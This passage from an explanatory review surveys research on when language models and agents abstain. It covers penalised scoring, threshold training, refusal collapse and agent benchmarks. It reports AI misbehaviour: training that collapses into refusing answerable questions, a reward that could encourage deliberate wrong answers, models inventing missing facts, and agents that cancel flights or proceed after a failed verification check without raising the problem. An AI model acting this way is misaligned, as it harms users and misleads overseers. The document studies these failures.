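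But a single number is easily misunderstood. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) said in its headline that Carbon was the least likely to hallucinate, apparently because of Carbon's net score, although Argon had a much lower hallucination rate. A single number can also be unstable. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI changed GPT-6 Astra's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% on launch day, and the previous model's from 12.2% to 9.4%. Within a few hours, Astra's advantage over its predecessor had grown from about threefold to nearly fivefold. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates.

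Traub and colleagues distinguish evaluating a system for deployment from evaluating a new confidence estimator, which resolves much of this disagreement. Someone deploying a system needs to know its risk and coverage at the threshold they will use. Developers of a new estimator don't know what thresholds others will choose, so they should compare methods over the whole risk-coverage curve.

Public leaderboards fall in between, because their readers have many uses in mind. A cheap compromise is to publish the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions next to the headline score. Anyone can then work out the score at their own penalty, as in the table above. Repeating the test with several stated penalties would be better, since it would also show how the model's behaviour changes, but it costs more. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,779 on their experiment with four models.

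### Who sets the penalty?

No benchmark can supply the right value of *L* for a particular use. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up expansion of an acronym does far less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. A general chatbot gets both kinds of question, and users rarely say how sure the model should be before it answers. An open rubric avoids this difficulty during a test by stating the penalty, but in ordinary use the developer, the business that deploys the model or the user still has to choose one. The model could also infer the stakes from the question, but testing that would require agreement on how severe different kinds of harm are, which Kalai and colleagues say is hard to assess.

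Artificial Analysis has begun to change its leaderboards. *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists AA-Omniscience as one of nine evaluations in the company's main index. Artificial Analysis also describes a separate index for decision-making models, which in November 2026 included multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, which was to change the tests that people already use. But this is only one company, and other leaderboards that followed it would also need a penalty. If one used 0.5 and another used 1, they could rank different models first even if each model's answers were the same on both.

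## Can a language model's abstention be set to match the cost of an error?

A quiz app and a clinic may use the same language model but need it to abstain below different confidence thresholds. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 in the quiz app and 9 in the clinic, the quiz app needs a threshold of 0.5 and the clinic needs one of 0.9. The operator can state the penalty or the threshold in the prompt, or use selective answering, which applies the threshold outside the model. Alternatively, the developer can train the model under the chosen penalty.

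### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Prompting takes the least work, since it needs no training or labelled answers. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested it on 12 checkpoints (saved versions) of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from four model families at three stages of training each. Half of the 1,000 short factual questions came from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. The prompts were open rubrics that used Kalai and colleagues' wording and stated the threshold explicitly.

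Moon also tested 500 of the questions with an added instruction to reply with only the answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average abstention rate.

| Prompt | No scoring rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, so the models answered more often at the stricter threshold.

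Four other open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, started well below 93%, so their abstention had more room to rise. With the line, they still abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

Moon breaks compliance with a stated threshold into three requirements:

1. Abstaining must be a reply that the model can give.
2. The model must compare the threshold with a probability of being right.
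3. The model must have a usable estimate of that probability, and use it.

The "I abstain" line helps only with the first, so a high abstention rate is no evidence that a model follows the threshold.

Nobody can observe a model's estimate directly, but researchers can test whether its decisions are consistent with the rule. If its estimate for a question is 0.8 regardless of the threshold stated in the prompt, it should answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 and abstain at 0.9 and above. A model following the rule with a fixed estimate would never abstain at 0.75 and then answer at 0.9. Moon's monotonicity check counts the questions with such reversals. Without the extra line, the share of questions with reversals ranged from 1.4% to 40.1% across the checkpoints, with a mean of 13.5%. Some reversals may be noise, and the stated threshold might itself change the model's estimate.

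Passing the check is weak evidence, however. With the line, reversals fell to between 0.2% and 7.6% of questions, but the models declined almost every question. Much of that abstention was unnecessary, because a calibrated threshold applied outside the models answered 46% of the same questions at 0.5, and 71% of those answers were correct.

Moon tested the comparison step separately by showing each model one of its own answers, stating the probability that it was right, and asking whether to give it under the rule. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. Two larger models scored higher, Qwen3-14B at 0.46 and Phi-4 at 0.31. But when these two answered real questions with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points.

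### Do larger models respond?

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In one test on graduate-level science questions, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. The models refused only 6% to 42% of the questions. When the researchers presented the same scores as a gamble, with no question to answer, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time.

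So the models could usually reason about the payoffs, but often failed to when they also had to answer a question. In one sampled reply, the model's confidence was 95%, and a right answer earned 1 point while a wrong one lost 8. The model concluded that the possible loss outweighed the gain, although the expected score for answering was 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55.

Wu and colleagues then split the task into separate prompts for answering, estimating confidence and deciding whether to abstain. With a penalty of 8, this raised the average score on the science questions from −3.47 to −1.31, still far below the zero a model gets by refusing everything. When the penalty was low, splitting the task slightly lowered the average scores.

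The clearest response to a stated threshold comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They tested GPT-4o and three open models with 27 to 671 billion parameters on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, raising the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but not at the level it was told. According to their fitted model, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when

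stated threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in per cent. If it had followed the instruction, the two would have been equal. Instead, at a confidence of 80%, the formula gives a threshold of 46%, so GPT-4o was already declining half of such questions when the prompt asked it to be only 46% sure. At a confidence of 60%, the figure is about 10%.

An operator who had measured this curve could state a threshold of 46% to get an effective threshold of 80%. But the model shifts gradually from answering to abstaining, and the curve depends on the model and probably on the prompt's wording. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on under 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and 13 raised abstention above 80% at a threshold of 100%.

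Kumaran and colleagues also showed that Gemma's internal confidence affects whether it abstains. They took the average difference between its activations (the numbers inside the network) on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added this difference to the activations or subtracted it from them while the model ran. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% at the lowest confidence setting to 7.0% at the highest. Gemma therefore meets part of the third requirement, but its weak point is matching its confidence to the number in the prompt.

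Other frontier models hardly changed how often they abstained when told the penalty for a wrong answer. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 of them with penalties from 1 to 100, and the models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions. The prompts may partly explain why these results differ from those of Kumaran and colleagues, who stated the threshold itself, while a model given a penalty has to work the threshold out. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more at higher thresholds, though still too little.

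### Training the level in

R-Tuning is an early form of abstention training. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers using this family of methods first ask the model the training questions and label those beyond its knowledge "I don't know". They then fine-tune the model on these labels in the ordinary way. The labels reflect what the model knew before fine-tuning, and they include no penalty that an operator could adjust.

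Fine-tuning on such decisions can also damage the model. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether to solve a problem or delegate it. Models trained on labels alone kept on average only 34% of their original performance in mathematics, while those trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own outputs, kept all of it.

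*TruthRL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models to abstain, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. This is the penalised score with *L* = 1, so its threshold is 0.5. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question and compares each reward with the group's average. If three responses are wrong and one abstains, the average is −0.75 and the abstention is 0.75 above it, so training makes abstention more likely. If two responses are right, one abstains and one is wrong, the average is 0.25 and the abstention is 0.25 below it, so training makes abstention less likely. In the TruthRL experiments, a reward that scored abstentions and errors the same drove abstention almost to zero.

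In principle, a developer can change the threshold by changing the rewards and retraining. Zhang and colleagues tried this by setting the reward for abstaining to −0.5, 0 and +0.5, which should set the threshold to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 respectively. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested each on TriviaQA, PopQA and Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google). In eight of the nine pairings of model and dataset, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points across the three rewards. Qwen3-8B, for example, answered 79%, 78% and 77% of TriviaQA. In the ninth pairing, Llama on PopQA, the share should have fallen as the reward increased, but it rose from 38% at −0.5 to 46% at +0.5.

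### Why training loses the penalty

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a step in GRPO that probably explains much of this. After subtracting the group's average reward, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that four of eight responses abstain and four are wrong, so the rewards are 0 and −*L*. The average is −*L*/2 and the standard deviation is *L*/2. After the division, every abstention has a value of +1 and every error has a value of −1, whether *L* is 1 or 9. The size of the penalty affects these values only in groups that contain right answers, errors and abstentions together. He, He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

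*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a single model on many thresholds. Each training prompt stated a threshold *t*, and the penalty for an error was *t*/(1 − *t*), but the model's error rates barely changed with *t*. He and colleagues reproduced this failure with GRPO while trying to explain it. The original study used PPO by default, so the division in GRPO may not fully explain its result.

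Leaving out the division preserves the penalty, but *t*/(1 − *t*) grows without limit as *t* approaches 1. It is 9 at a threshold of 0.9 and 99 at 0.99, so a few questions with very high thresholds can dominate training. He and colleagues therefore multiply the rewards at a given threshold by (1 − *t*)^*b* and raise *b* from 0 to 1 during training. The factor is the same for right answers, errors and abstentions, so it doesn't change the best decision.

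With these changes, a 4-billion-parameter model did respond to the stated threshold. Across eight tests of mathematics, science and factual knowledge, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49%. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. So one model can learn to adjust, although its accuracy was still short of the 90% target. It fell furthest from its targets on obscure facts.

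Other attempts have produced weaker control. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on several stated penalties, its abstention rate varied by 8 points, compared with 34 points across models trained for one penalty each. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, also left out the division, but coverage fell by only about 2 points when they raised the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85. Their rewards were 1 − *t* for a right answer and −*t* for an error, the same as in He and colleagues' formula when *b* is 1. The small drop in coverage is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that keeping *b* at 1 throughout training fails to separate the thresholds. Terven and colleagues also used only 504 training questions.

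A learned decision to answer or abstain can also depend on wording. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.75, which was not in the training data, the model answered 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that to at least 93%.

### Collapse into refusal

Abstention training can go wrong in a more extreme way, as Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain. Let *a* be the model's probability of answering a question and *v* the adjustable quantity that controls it, with *a* = 1/(1 + e^−*v*). Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Each step then changes *v* in proportion to

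*a*(1 − *a*) × [*m* − *β*(*v* − *v*₀)]

where *m* is the expected score for answering, *v*₀ is the original value and *β* is the strength of the pull towards it. The factor *a*(1 − *a*) multiplies both the reward and the pull. It is 0.25 when *a* is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when *a* is 0.001. Once a model has almost stopped answering, neither force is strong enough to bring it back quickly.

This would do little harm if every question had its own *v*, and the model would settle close to Chow's rule. But the questions share parameters, so when answering everything loses points on average, learning to abstain on hard questions also makes the model more likely to abstain on easy ones. The average reward rises from below zero towards zero as this happens, so the training curve looks like progress.

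Che and colleagues produced this collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On 500 questions that it could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When it was forced to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right. When the researchers removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and recovered only after more than 6,000.

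The researchers deliberately built the training mixture so that answering every question would lose points. Many real mixtures may not have this property, and Che and colleagues suggest this as one reason TruthRL did not collapse. The TruthRL models that Zhang and colleagues trained still answered between 19% and 92% of questions, so the division in GRPO explains their narrow range of answer rates better than the slide into refusal does.

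### Applying the threshold outside the model

Selective answering avoids these training problems because the operator sets the threshold in software. Raising the threshold can never increase coverage. To test whether a model that has learned to abstain is better at choosing which questions to answer, Zhang and colleagues compared systems at the same coverage and split the difference in risk into two parts.

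Start with *N* questions, of which the original model gets a share *r*₀ wrong. A method that answers a share *c* of the questions can reduce the number of errors by turning wrong answers into right ones, minus any right answers that it spoils. It can also withhold answers that would have been wrong. Dividing the remaining errors by the *cN* questions answered gives

risk = *r*₀/*c* − *G*ans − [(1 − *c*)/*c*] × *G*dis

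*G*ans is *answering ability*, the net number of corrected answers per question answered. *G*dis is *distinguishing ability*, the share of abstentions on which the original model would have been wrong.

With *r*₀ = 0.40, the original model makes 400 errors on 1,000 questions. At a coverage of 0.70, the system abstains on 300 questions, and at a distinguishing ability of 0.85, 255 of those would have been errors. That leaves 145 errors among 700 answers, a risk of 20.7%. If training also adds 5 points of answering ability, it removes another 35 errors (5% of 700), leaving 110 and a risk of 15.7%. Better abstention alone would give the same improvement only if distinguishing ability rose from 0.85 to about 0.97.

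Averaged over the nine pairings of model and test, TruthRL and selective answering with semantic entropy had nearly the same distinguishing ability (84.3% and 84.6%), but TruthRL's answering ability was about 5 points higher because reinforcement learning had also made the model more accurate. The token-probability score's distinguishing ability was only 59%, so comparing TruthRL with that score alone would have overstated the benefit of abstention training.

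Zhang and colleagues then trained each model for accuracy alone and applied a threshold afterwards. The table shows average risk over the nine pairings, with a probe as the confidence estimator. UCPO is a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the value of abstaining during training to prevent collapse.

| Trained method, whose coverage the others match | Risk of the trained method | Threshold on the original model | Threshold after accuracy training |
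|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The original model with a threshold already beats R-Tuning and UCPO on average. TruthRL is harder to beat. Accuracy training plus a probe had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons across TruthRL's three reward settings, and its risk averaged 1.5 points lower over all 27. That lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where it was 5 points, while TruthRL was slightly better on average on the other two models. The two approaches seem about equally accurate, but with the outside threshold the operator can change coverage without retraining.

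Developers can also train the confidence score itself. Che and colleagues make the model answer every question and report a confidence *q*. The reward is 1 − (*Y* − *q*)², where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model does best by reporting its true probability of being right. They add a second reward for right answers because the first alone could encourage deliberate mistakes. With the first reward alone, a model with a 30% chance of being right would average 0.79 by reporting 0.3, but it could get 1 by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting 0. On the mixture that had caused the collapse, this training raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage from 47% to about 80% and also raised its accuracy.

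### Evidence against the outside threshold

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each error penalty, and the models abstained at clearly different rates. On difficult mathematics problems, raising the training penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of all problems, while abstention rose from almost zero to 34%. When both models are scored with a penalty of 10, the one trained with that penalty earns about 0.35 per problem and the one trained without a penalty earns about −0.25. The separately trained models also outperformed an external threshold whenever errors were penalised, especially when the penalty was high.

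The outside threshold in this comparison was applied to the confidence that the model stated in words. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a better confidence estimator would have narrowed the gap, but they did not train models for penalties as high as 10. Training for high penalties is also risky, since a penalty of 20 made the model abstain on every problem in a set of logic puzzles.

He et al. also compared their adjustable model with applying thresholds to stated confidence. The threshold approach had a higher average score across penalties at 4 billion parameters (0.235 against 0.214), but the adjustable model scored higher at 30 billion (0.261 against 0.236).

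A more serious weakness is calibration. Comparing estimators at matched coverage tests only whether they rank right answers above wrong ones. An operator with a penalty of 3 needs to know which answers are at least 75% likely to be right, and a score calibrated on one kind of question can be miscalibrated on another. Moon used a score called P(True), the probability that the model assigns to "correct" when asked to judge its own answer. When this score was calibrated on labelled answers from the test questions themselves, an outside threshold of 0.5 beat the "I abstain" prompt in all 12 checkpoints. At 0.75, the difference was too small to show which method was better.

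Moon then calibrated the score on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA. At 0.5 the advantage disappeared. At 0.75 the system answered 29% of the questions and did worse than both the prompt and a system that always abstains. When calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it was too cautious but still beat the prompt at 0.5. This is probably because PopQA has more obscure questions, so an answer with the same score is less likely to be correct there.

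Terven and colleagues found the same weakness in a more elaborate system, a separately trained selector that judges Qwen3-14B's answers. On TriviaQA, the selector had 30.9% coverage and 14.5% risk, compared with 20.2% coverage and 23.0% risk for a calibrated P(True) score. When applied to Natural Questions without recalibration, the selector beat the P(True) score on average but did slightly worse than always abstaining.

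Recalibrating may not take many labels. In Moon's experiments with OLMo 3 7B at a threshold of 0.75, 100 labelled answers were too few to beat always abstaining, but 200 were enough, and using 2,540 improved the results only slightly. Those labels came from TriviaQA, as did half of the test questions, and someone would have to collect new labels whenever the questions changed.

### The experiment that would decide

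None of these studies compares the best version of each approach. Mohamadi et al. and He et al. based their outside thresholds on stated confidence. Zhang et al. used strong estimators but compared them with models that barely responded to the penalty.

A decisive experiment would start from one model and give every approach the same training questions and computing budget. The first approach would train a separate model for each penalty. The second would train one model to follow stated thresholds, using the method of He and colleagues. The third would train a model for accuracy alone, then add a calibrated probe and an external threshold. Researchers would test every approach at penalties of 1, 3, 9 and 19, first on familiar questions and then on a different dataset, with 200 labelled answers from the new dataset available to each. The scores at each penalty would show which approach an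 operator should use, and the decomposition would show whether the best one abstained better or only answered better. If the specialised models still scored highest at penalties of 9 and 19 with no advantage in answering ability, training a model to abstain would be worth the loss of control.

The choice of models and tasks also matters. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and from short factual questions, nearly all of which have a right answer. The larger commercial models described here date mainly from 2024 and 2025 and appear only in the prompting studies. Zhang and colleagues propose testing larger models and agents next. An agent may receive a single pass-or-fail mark only after many actions, which makes it harder to reward abstention at the right moment and to calibrate a threshold.

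## Do models notice when no answer or action is right?

Some questions can't be answered as asked because they leave out necessary information. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give the dog without saying what it weighs. More veterinary knowledge would not help the model answer, whereas a model with more knowledge could answer a question about an obscure footballer's birthplace.

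In principle, Chow's rule still gives the right decision. Any dose the model names could be right only by luck, so *p* is close to zero and the system should abstain. But *p* is hard to estimate. If the model assumes a 10 kg dog every time, all ten samples will give 50 mg and the semantic entropy will be 0, which normally means high confidence. A probe fitted only to questions that have answers may do no better, since nothing in its training data resembles this case. False premises cause the same problem. For example, a model asked when Einstein won his second Nobel Prize might give the same year every time.

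So a system also has to judge whether the question has an answer, given what the user has supplied. When a detail is missing, such as the dog's weight, asking for it is more useful than replying "I don't know".

### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets and assembled a benchmark of 20, with over 35,000 unanswerable questions alongside answerable ones. They sorted the unanswerable questions into six kinds. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some concern recent events, so the model's knowledge may be out of date. Others depend on personal opinion, leave out a necessary detail (such as a dog's weight), or don't make clear what the user wants.

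Any reply that avoided a definite answer counted as an abstention, including a request for clarification. A small language model classified the replies, and its classifications matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

Abstention recall across the 20 models ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Model size made almost no difference on average. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

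The most surprising result was that training models to work through a problem at length before answering made them abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of these reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models were more accurate on answerable questions. The researchers made some of the unanswerable problems by deleting everything before the final question, which might leave only "How many apples does she have left?" The reasoning models often invented the missing numbers.

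Two further experiments support the same conclusion. When the researchers let s1.1, one of the reasoning models, think for longer, its accuracy rose, while its abstention stayed flat on one mathematics dataset and fell on another. They also tested versions of the model Tülu 3 saved at successive stages of training. Abstention mostly improved during the early stages, then got worse after reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers. A likely reason is that such training contains few problems for which the right response is to abstain.

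The 24% figure comes from only two reasoning models, both built on open models from 2024. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many more needless abstentions. At least some of the lost behaviour is therefore easy to recover.

### Newer models

The best evidence on current models comes from a much smaller test. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers about the Arctic. Each question had two versions, both with an option to abstain. One included the right answer, and the other replaced it with a fourth wrong answer. A model that recognised the right answer in the first version should abstain in the second.

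The table shows five of the eight models. The last column is worked out from the published scores and is approximate.

| Model | Abstained, right answer present | Abstained, right answer removed | Accuracy of the answers it gave, right answer present |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
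| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by an average of only 5 percentage points across the eight models, and the rise was statistically clear only for Astra and Fable 5.1. The rise was small partly because a model that can't identify the right answer can't detect its removal, but this doesn't fully explain the result. Sol chose the right answer on well over half of the questions, more than twice the rate expected from guessing, yet when that answer was removed it still chose another option 98% of the time. Astra, the most careful model, was nearly always right when it answered questions that included the right answer, but it picked a wrong option on 26% of the questions without one.

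Some frontier models now abstain a great deal, which was less true in 2025, but their abstention depends only weakly on whether a right answer is available. The test is limited because no Arctic scientist checked the questions, and a model may take a multiple-choice question as a request for the best option on the list. *DeclineCraft* (2026) suggests that reasoning can still make models worse at abstaining. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on fewer unanswerable questions with its thinking mode on than off, whether or not it could retrieve documents. Some of the difference may come from replies that denied the question's premise, which the benchmark also tracks.

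### Models that register the problem and answer anyway

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Yi Liu, Xiangyu Liu and colleagues (2025) found evidence that a model can invent a missing number even when it has detected that the number is missing. They tested five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on competition-style mathematics problems that other researchers had made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a key fact or the question itself. Although the prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable, the weakest model abstained on only 17% of the unanswerable problems in the main test, and the strongest on 54%.

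When the model failed, it either made up the missing information and gave an answer, or kept repeating the same reasoning until it ran out of its 10,000 tokens, often after writing that the problem lacked information.

The researchers then interrupted the reasoning at intermediate points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular cases, the model could abstain correctly at one of these points. It could often explain the flaw too, but the prompt for that asked why the question was unanswerable, which revealed that it was. Better evidence comes from probes that Yi Liu and colleagues trained to separate answerable from unanswerable problems. By the end of the reasoning, most probes were right more than 80% of the time.

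Even when a probe shows that the information is present, the model may make little use of it. An operator can still use it, however. Yi Liu and colleagues monitored each model's activations during reasoning and steered the model towards abstaining when the activations indicated an unsolvable problem. Abstention rose from 17% to 61% in the weakest model and from 54% to 78% in the strongest. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by 1 to 2.5 points in four of the five models and rose slightly in the fifth.

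Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that decide the matter. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions, some of them unanswerable. Just before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible token a score. The researchers listed the tokens that tend to begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Insufficient evidence", and computed

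margin = highest score of any other token − highest score of an abstention token.

A positive margin means the model is about to answer, and the margin's sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. On average, a randomly chosen answerable question had a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one 81% of the time. But 27% of the unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more.

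The final scores are nearly the sum of contributions from the model's components, so the researchers could test which components change the margin. They attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while also applying pressure to push all the gates open or all of them shut. The components whose gates resisted this pressure formed what they call the circuit, typically about 5% of all components. Those that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers than those that promote abstention. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the signal to abstain is often too late and too weak to reverse a decision to answer that has been building up.

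Their own experiments complicate this explanation. Disabling the components that promote answering, which should have made the models abstain more, flipped 32% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3% the other way. It also made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. These components seem to carry information about whether a question is answerable, as well as promote answering. The models also abstained on 32% of the answerable questions. These mistakes were comparable in number to the cases where the models answered unanswerable questions, and a theory of excessive commitment does not explain them.

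The practical result is stronger. A small classifier that took the circuit's components as input was right 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the sign of the margin, and cut needless abstentions from 32% to 13%. It also beat the margin on two datasets it had not been trained on. Together with the mathematics results, this suggests that small models often contain a better estimate of whether a question can be answered than their replies show. Both studies needed access to the models' activations, so neither shows whether the same holds for the largest commercial models.

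### Agents and AgentAbstain

An *agent* is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, such as a booking system or an email account. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer to an unanswerable question, but an agent that acts when no action is right may have deleted files before the user notices.

*AgentAbstain* (Xun Liu, Yi Evie Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ only in one change to the instruction, the tools or the data. The agent should do what the user asks in one version and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. The changes cover eight scenarios. The last column gives the share of pairs that agents got right, averaged over the 17 models tested.

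| Scenario | Example | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | The user does not say which flight | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | "Clean up my Gmail" could mean archive or delete | 39% |
| Conflicting constraints | Book the same cabin class, and a different one | 33% |
| High stakes | Permanently delete every file in the folder | 36% |
| Insufficient tools | The required verification tool does not exist | 67% |
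| Tool failure | The required tool returns only errors | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | A file is dated 2024 in one record and 2025 in another | 28% |
| Risk found on the way | A document turns out to be under a legal hold | 55% |

About half of the pairs require a change, such as sending an email, and the rest require only information. When a change is required, a program checks the log of tool calls to see whether the agent took the critical action, and a language model judges whether the agent's final message amounts to an abstention. Both results have to match what the agent should have done. The information tasks leave only the final message to grade, so the language model's judgment alone decides the result.

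A pair counts only if the agent gets both versions right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the task and acts with probability *q* gets both versions right with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 25%.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 59.5% of pairs right and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%, a tie given the margin of error of about 5.5 points. The average was 46%. Agents passed 81% of the tasks where they should act but only 59% of those where they should abstain.

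### The cancelled flight

The AgentAbstain paper opens with an example in which a user asks a travel agent to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. A careful agent would check that the next departure has a window seat before cancelling anything. The failing models cancelled the flight first and then found no suitable alternative. They reported this accurately, but only after leaving the user without a flight.

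In the benchmark, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which Xun Liu and colleagues call *post-hoc abstention*. The contradiction was in the original request, so the models could have found it without calling any tool. They fail the benchmark because the log shows the cancellation. A test that checked only the final message could have passed them, because that message explains the problem and stops.

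The case also shows where the simple theory of abstention fails. Chow's rule gives abstention one fixed cost, but here the cost depends on when the agent stops. Suppose a clarifying question costs the traveller £5 worth of trouble and the original booking is worth £300. Stopping before the cancellation costs £5, and stopping after it costs £305. The agent therefore has to decide before each irreversible step whether to stop, using whatever it can still check easily at that point.

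Post-hoc abstention occurred in only 2.6% of the runs where agents should have abstained, though GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did it in roughly a tenth of their runs on tasks that asked for a change. In 20% of runs, the agent took the critical action and didn't raise the problem. In another 18%, it took no critical action but never explained why, which is safe but leaves the user waiting.

Late discovery also explains fewer of the failures than the flight example suggests. For the three scenarios in which the problem appears only once work has begun, Xun Liu and colleagues found the point in each log where a tool first revealed it. Among the failures, 74% came after that point, only 3% involved a critical action before it, and in the rest the agent never looked in the right place. The researchers interpret this as a failure to comply rather than a failure of awareness. That goes a little beyond the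 evidence, because the warning was in the text the model received, but we can't tell from the logs whether the model registered it.

Some individual cases do support their reading. One task allowed a cancellation only if a verification tool succeeded, and the tool always returned an error. GPT-5 tried it four times and refused to cancel. GPT-5.5 tried it five times and cancelled anyway, while Opus 4.7 used a different tool instead to confirm the traveller's identity. In another task, three models attempted a $5 million transfer from a personal account that held less than $5,000. The simulated bank declined it, but nothing the models did would have prevented the loss if the money had been there.

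### Stopping, blocking and asking

Xun Liu and colleagues compare their benchmark, AgentAbstain, with two other papers from 2026 on the same problem. *Agentic Abstention*, by Luo, Wen and Wang, adapted existing tests of web shopping, command-line work and question answering so that some tasks became impossible. It measured whether agents stopped and how quickly. AgentAbstain doesn't measure delay, apart from recording whether the agent took a critical action, but it covers more kinds of problems that emerge during a task, including conflicting evidence and risky actions.

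Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, in *Designing for Doubt*, propose a checkpoint outside the model that blocks a tool call if the request is underspecified, something remains unverified, or the agent lacks the authority to proceed. The checkpoint then asks the user, runs a limited check or hands the task over. They evaluate this approach on 144 scenarios. It looks like the most direct solution for the cancelled flight, because the software could refuse any cancellation until a replacement seat is on hold. But somebody has to recognise in advance which calls are dangerous and what each one requires.

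*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests a narrower skill, asking for help, in more detail. Each of its 300 programming and database tasks contains three to five hidden "blockers", such as a missing value or two contradictory requirements. Most become apparent only as the agent works. The agent can question a simulated colleague, who supplies the missing information if a question targets a blocker and otherwise calls the question irrelevant.

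Claude Opus 4.6 completed 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it was given all the information. When it had to ask for the information, it completed 39%, the best result of four models. On the programming tasks, its completion rate fell from 69% to 9%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 67% to 1%.

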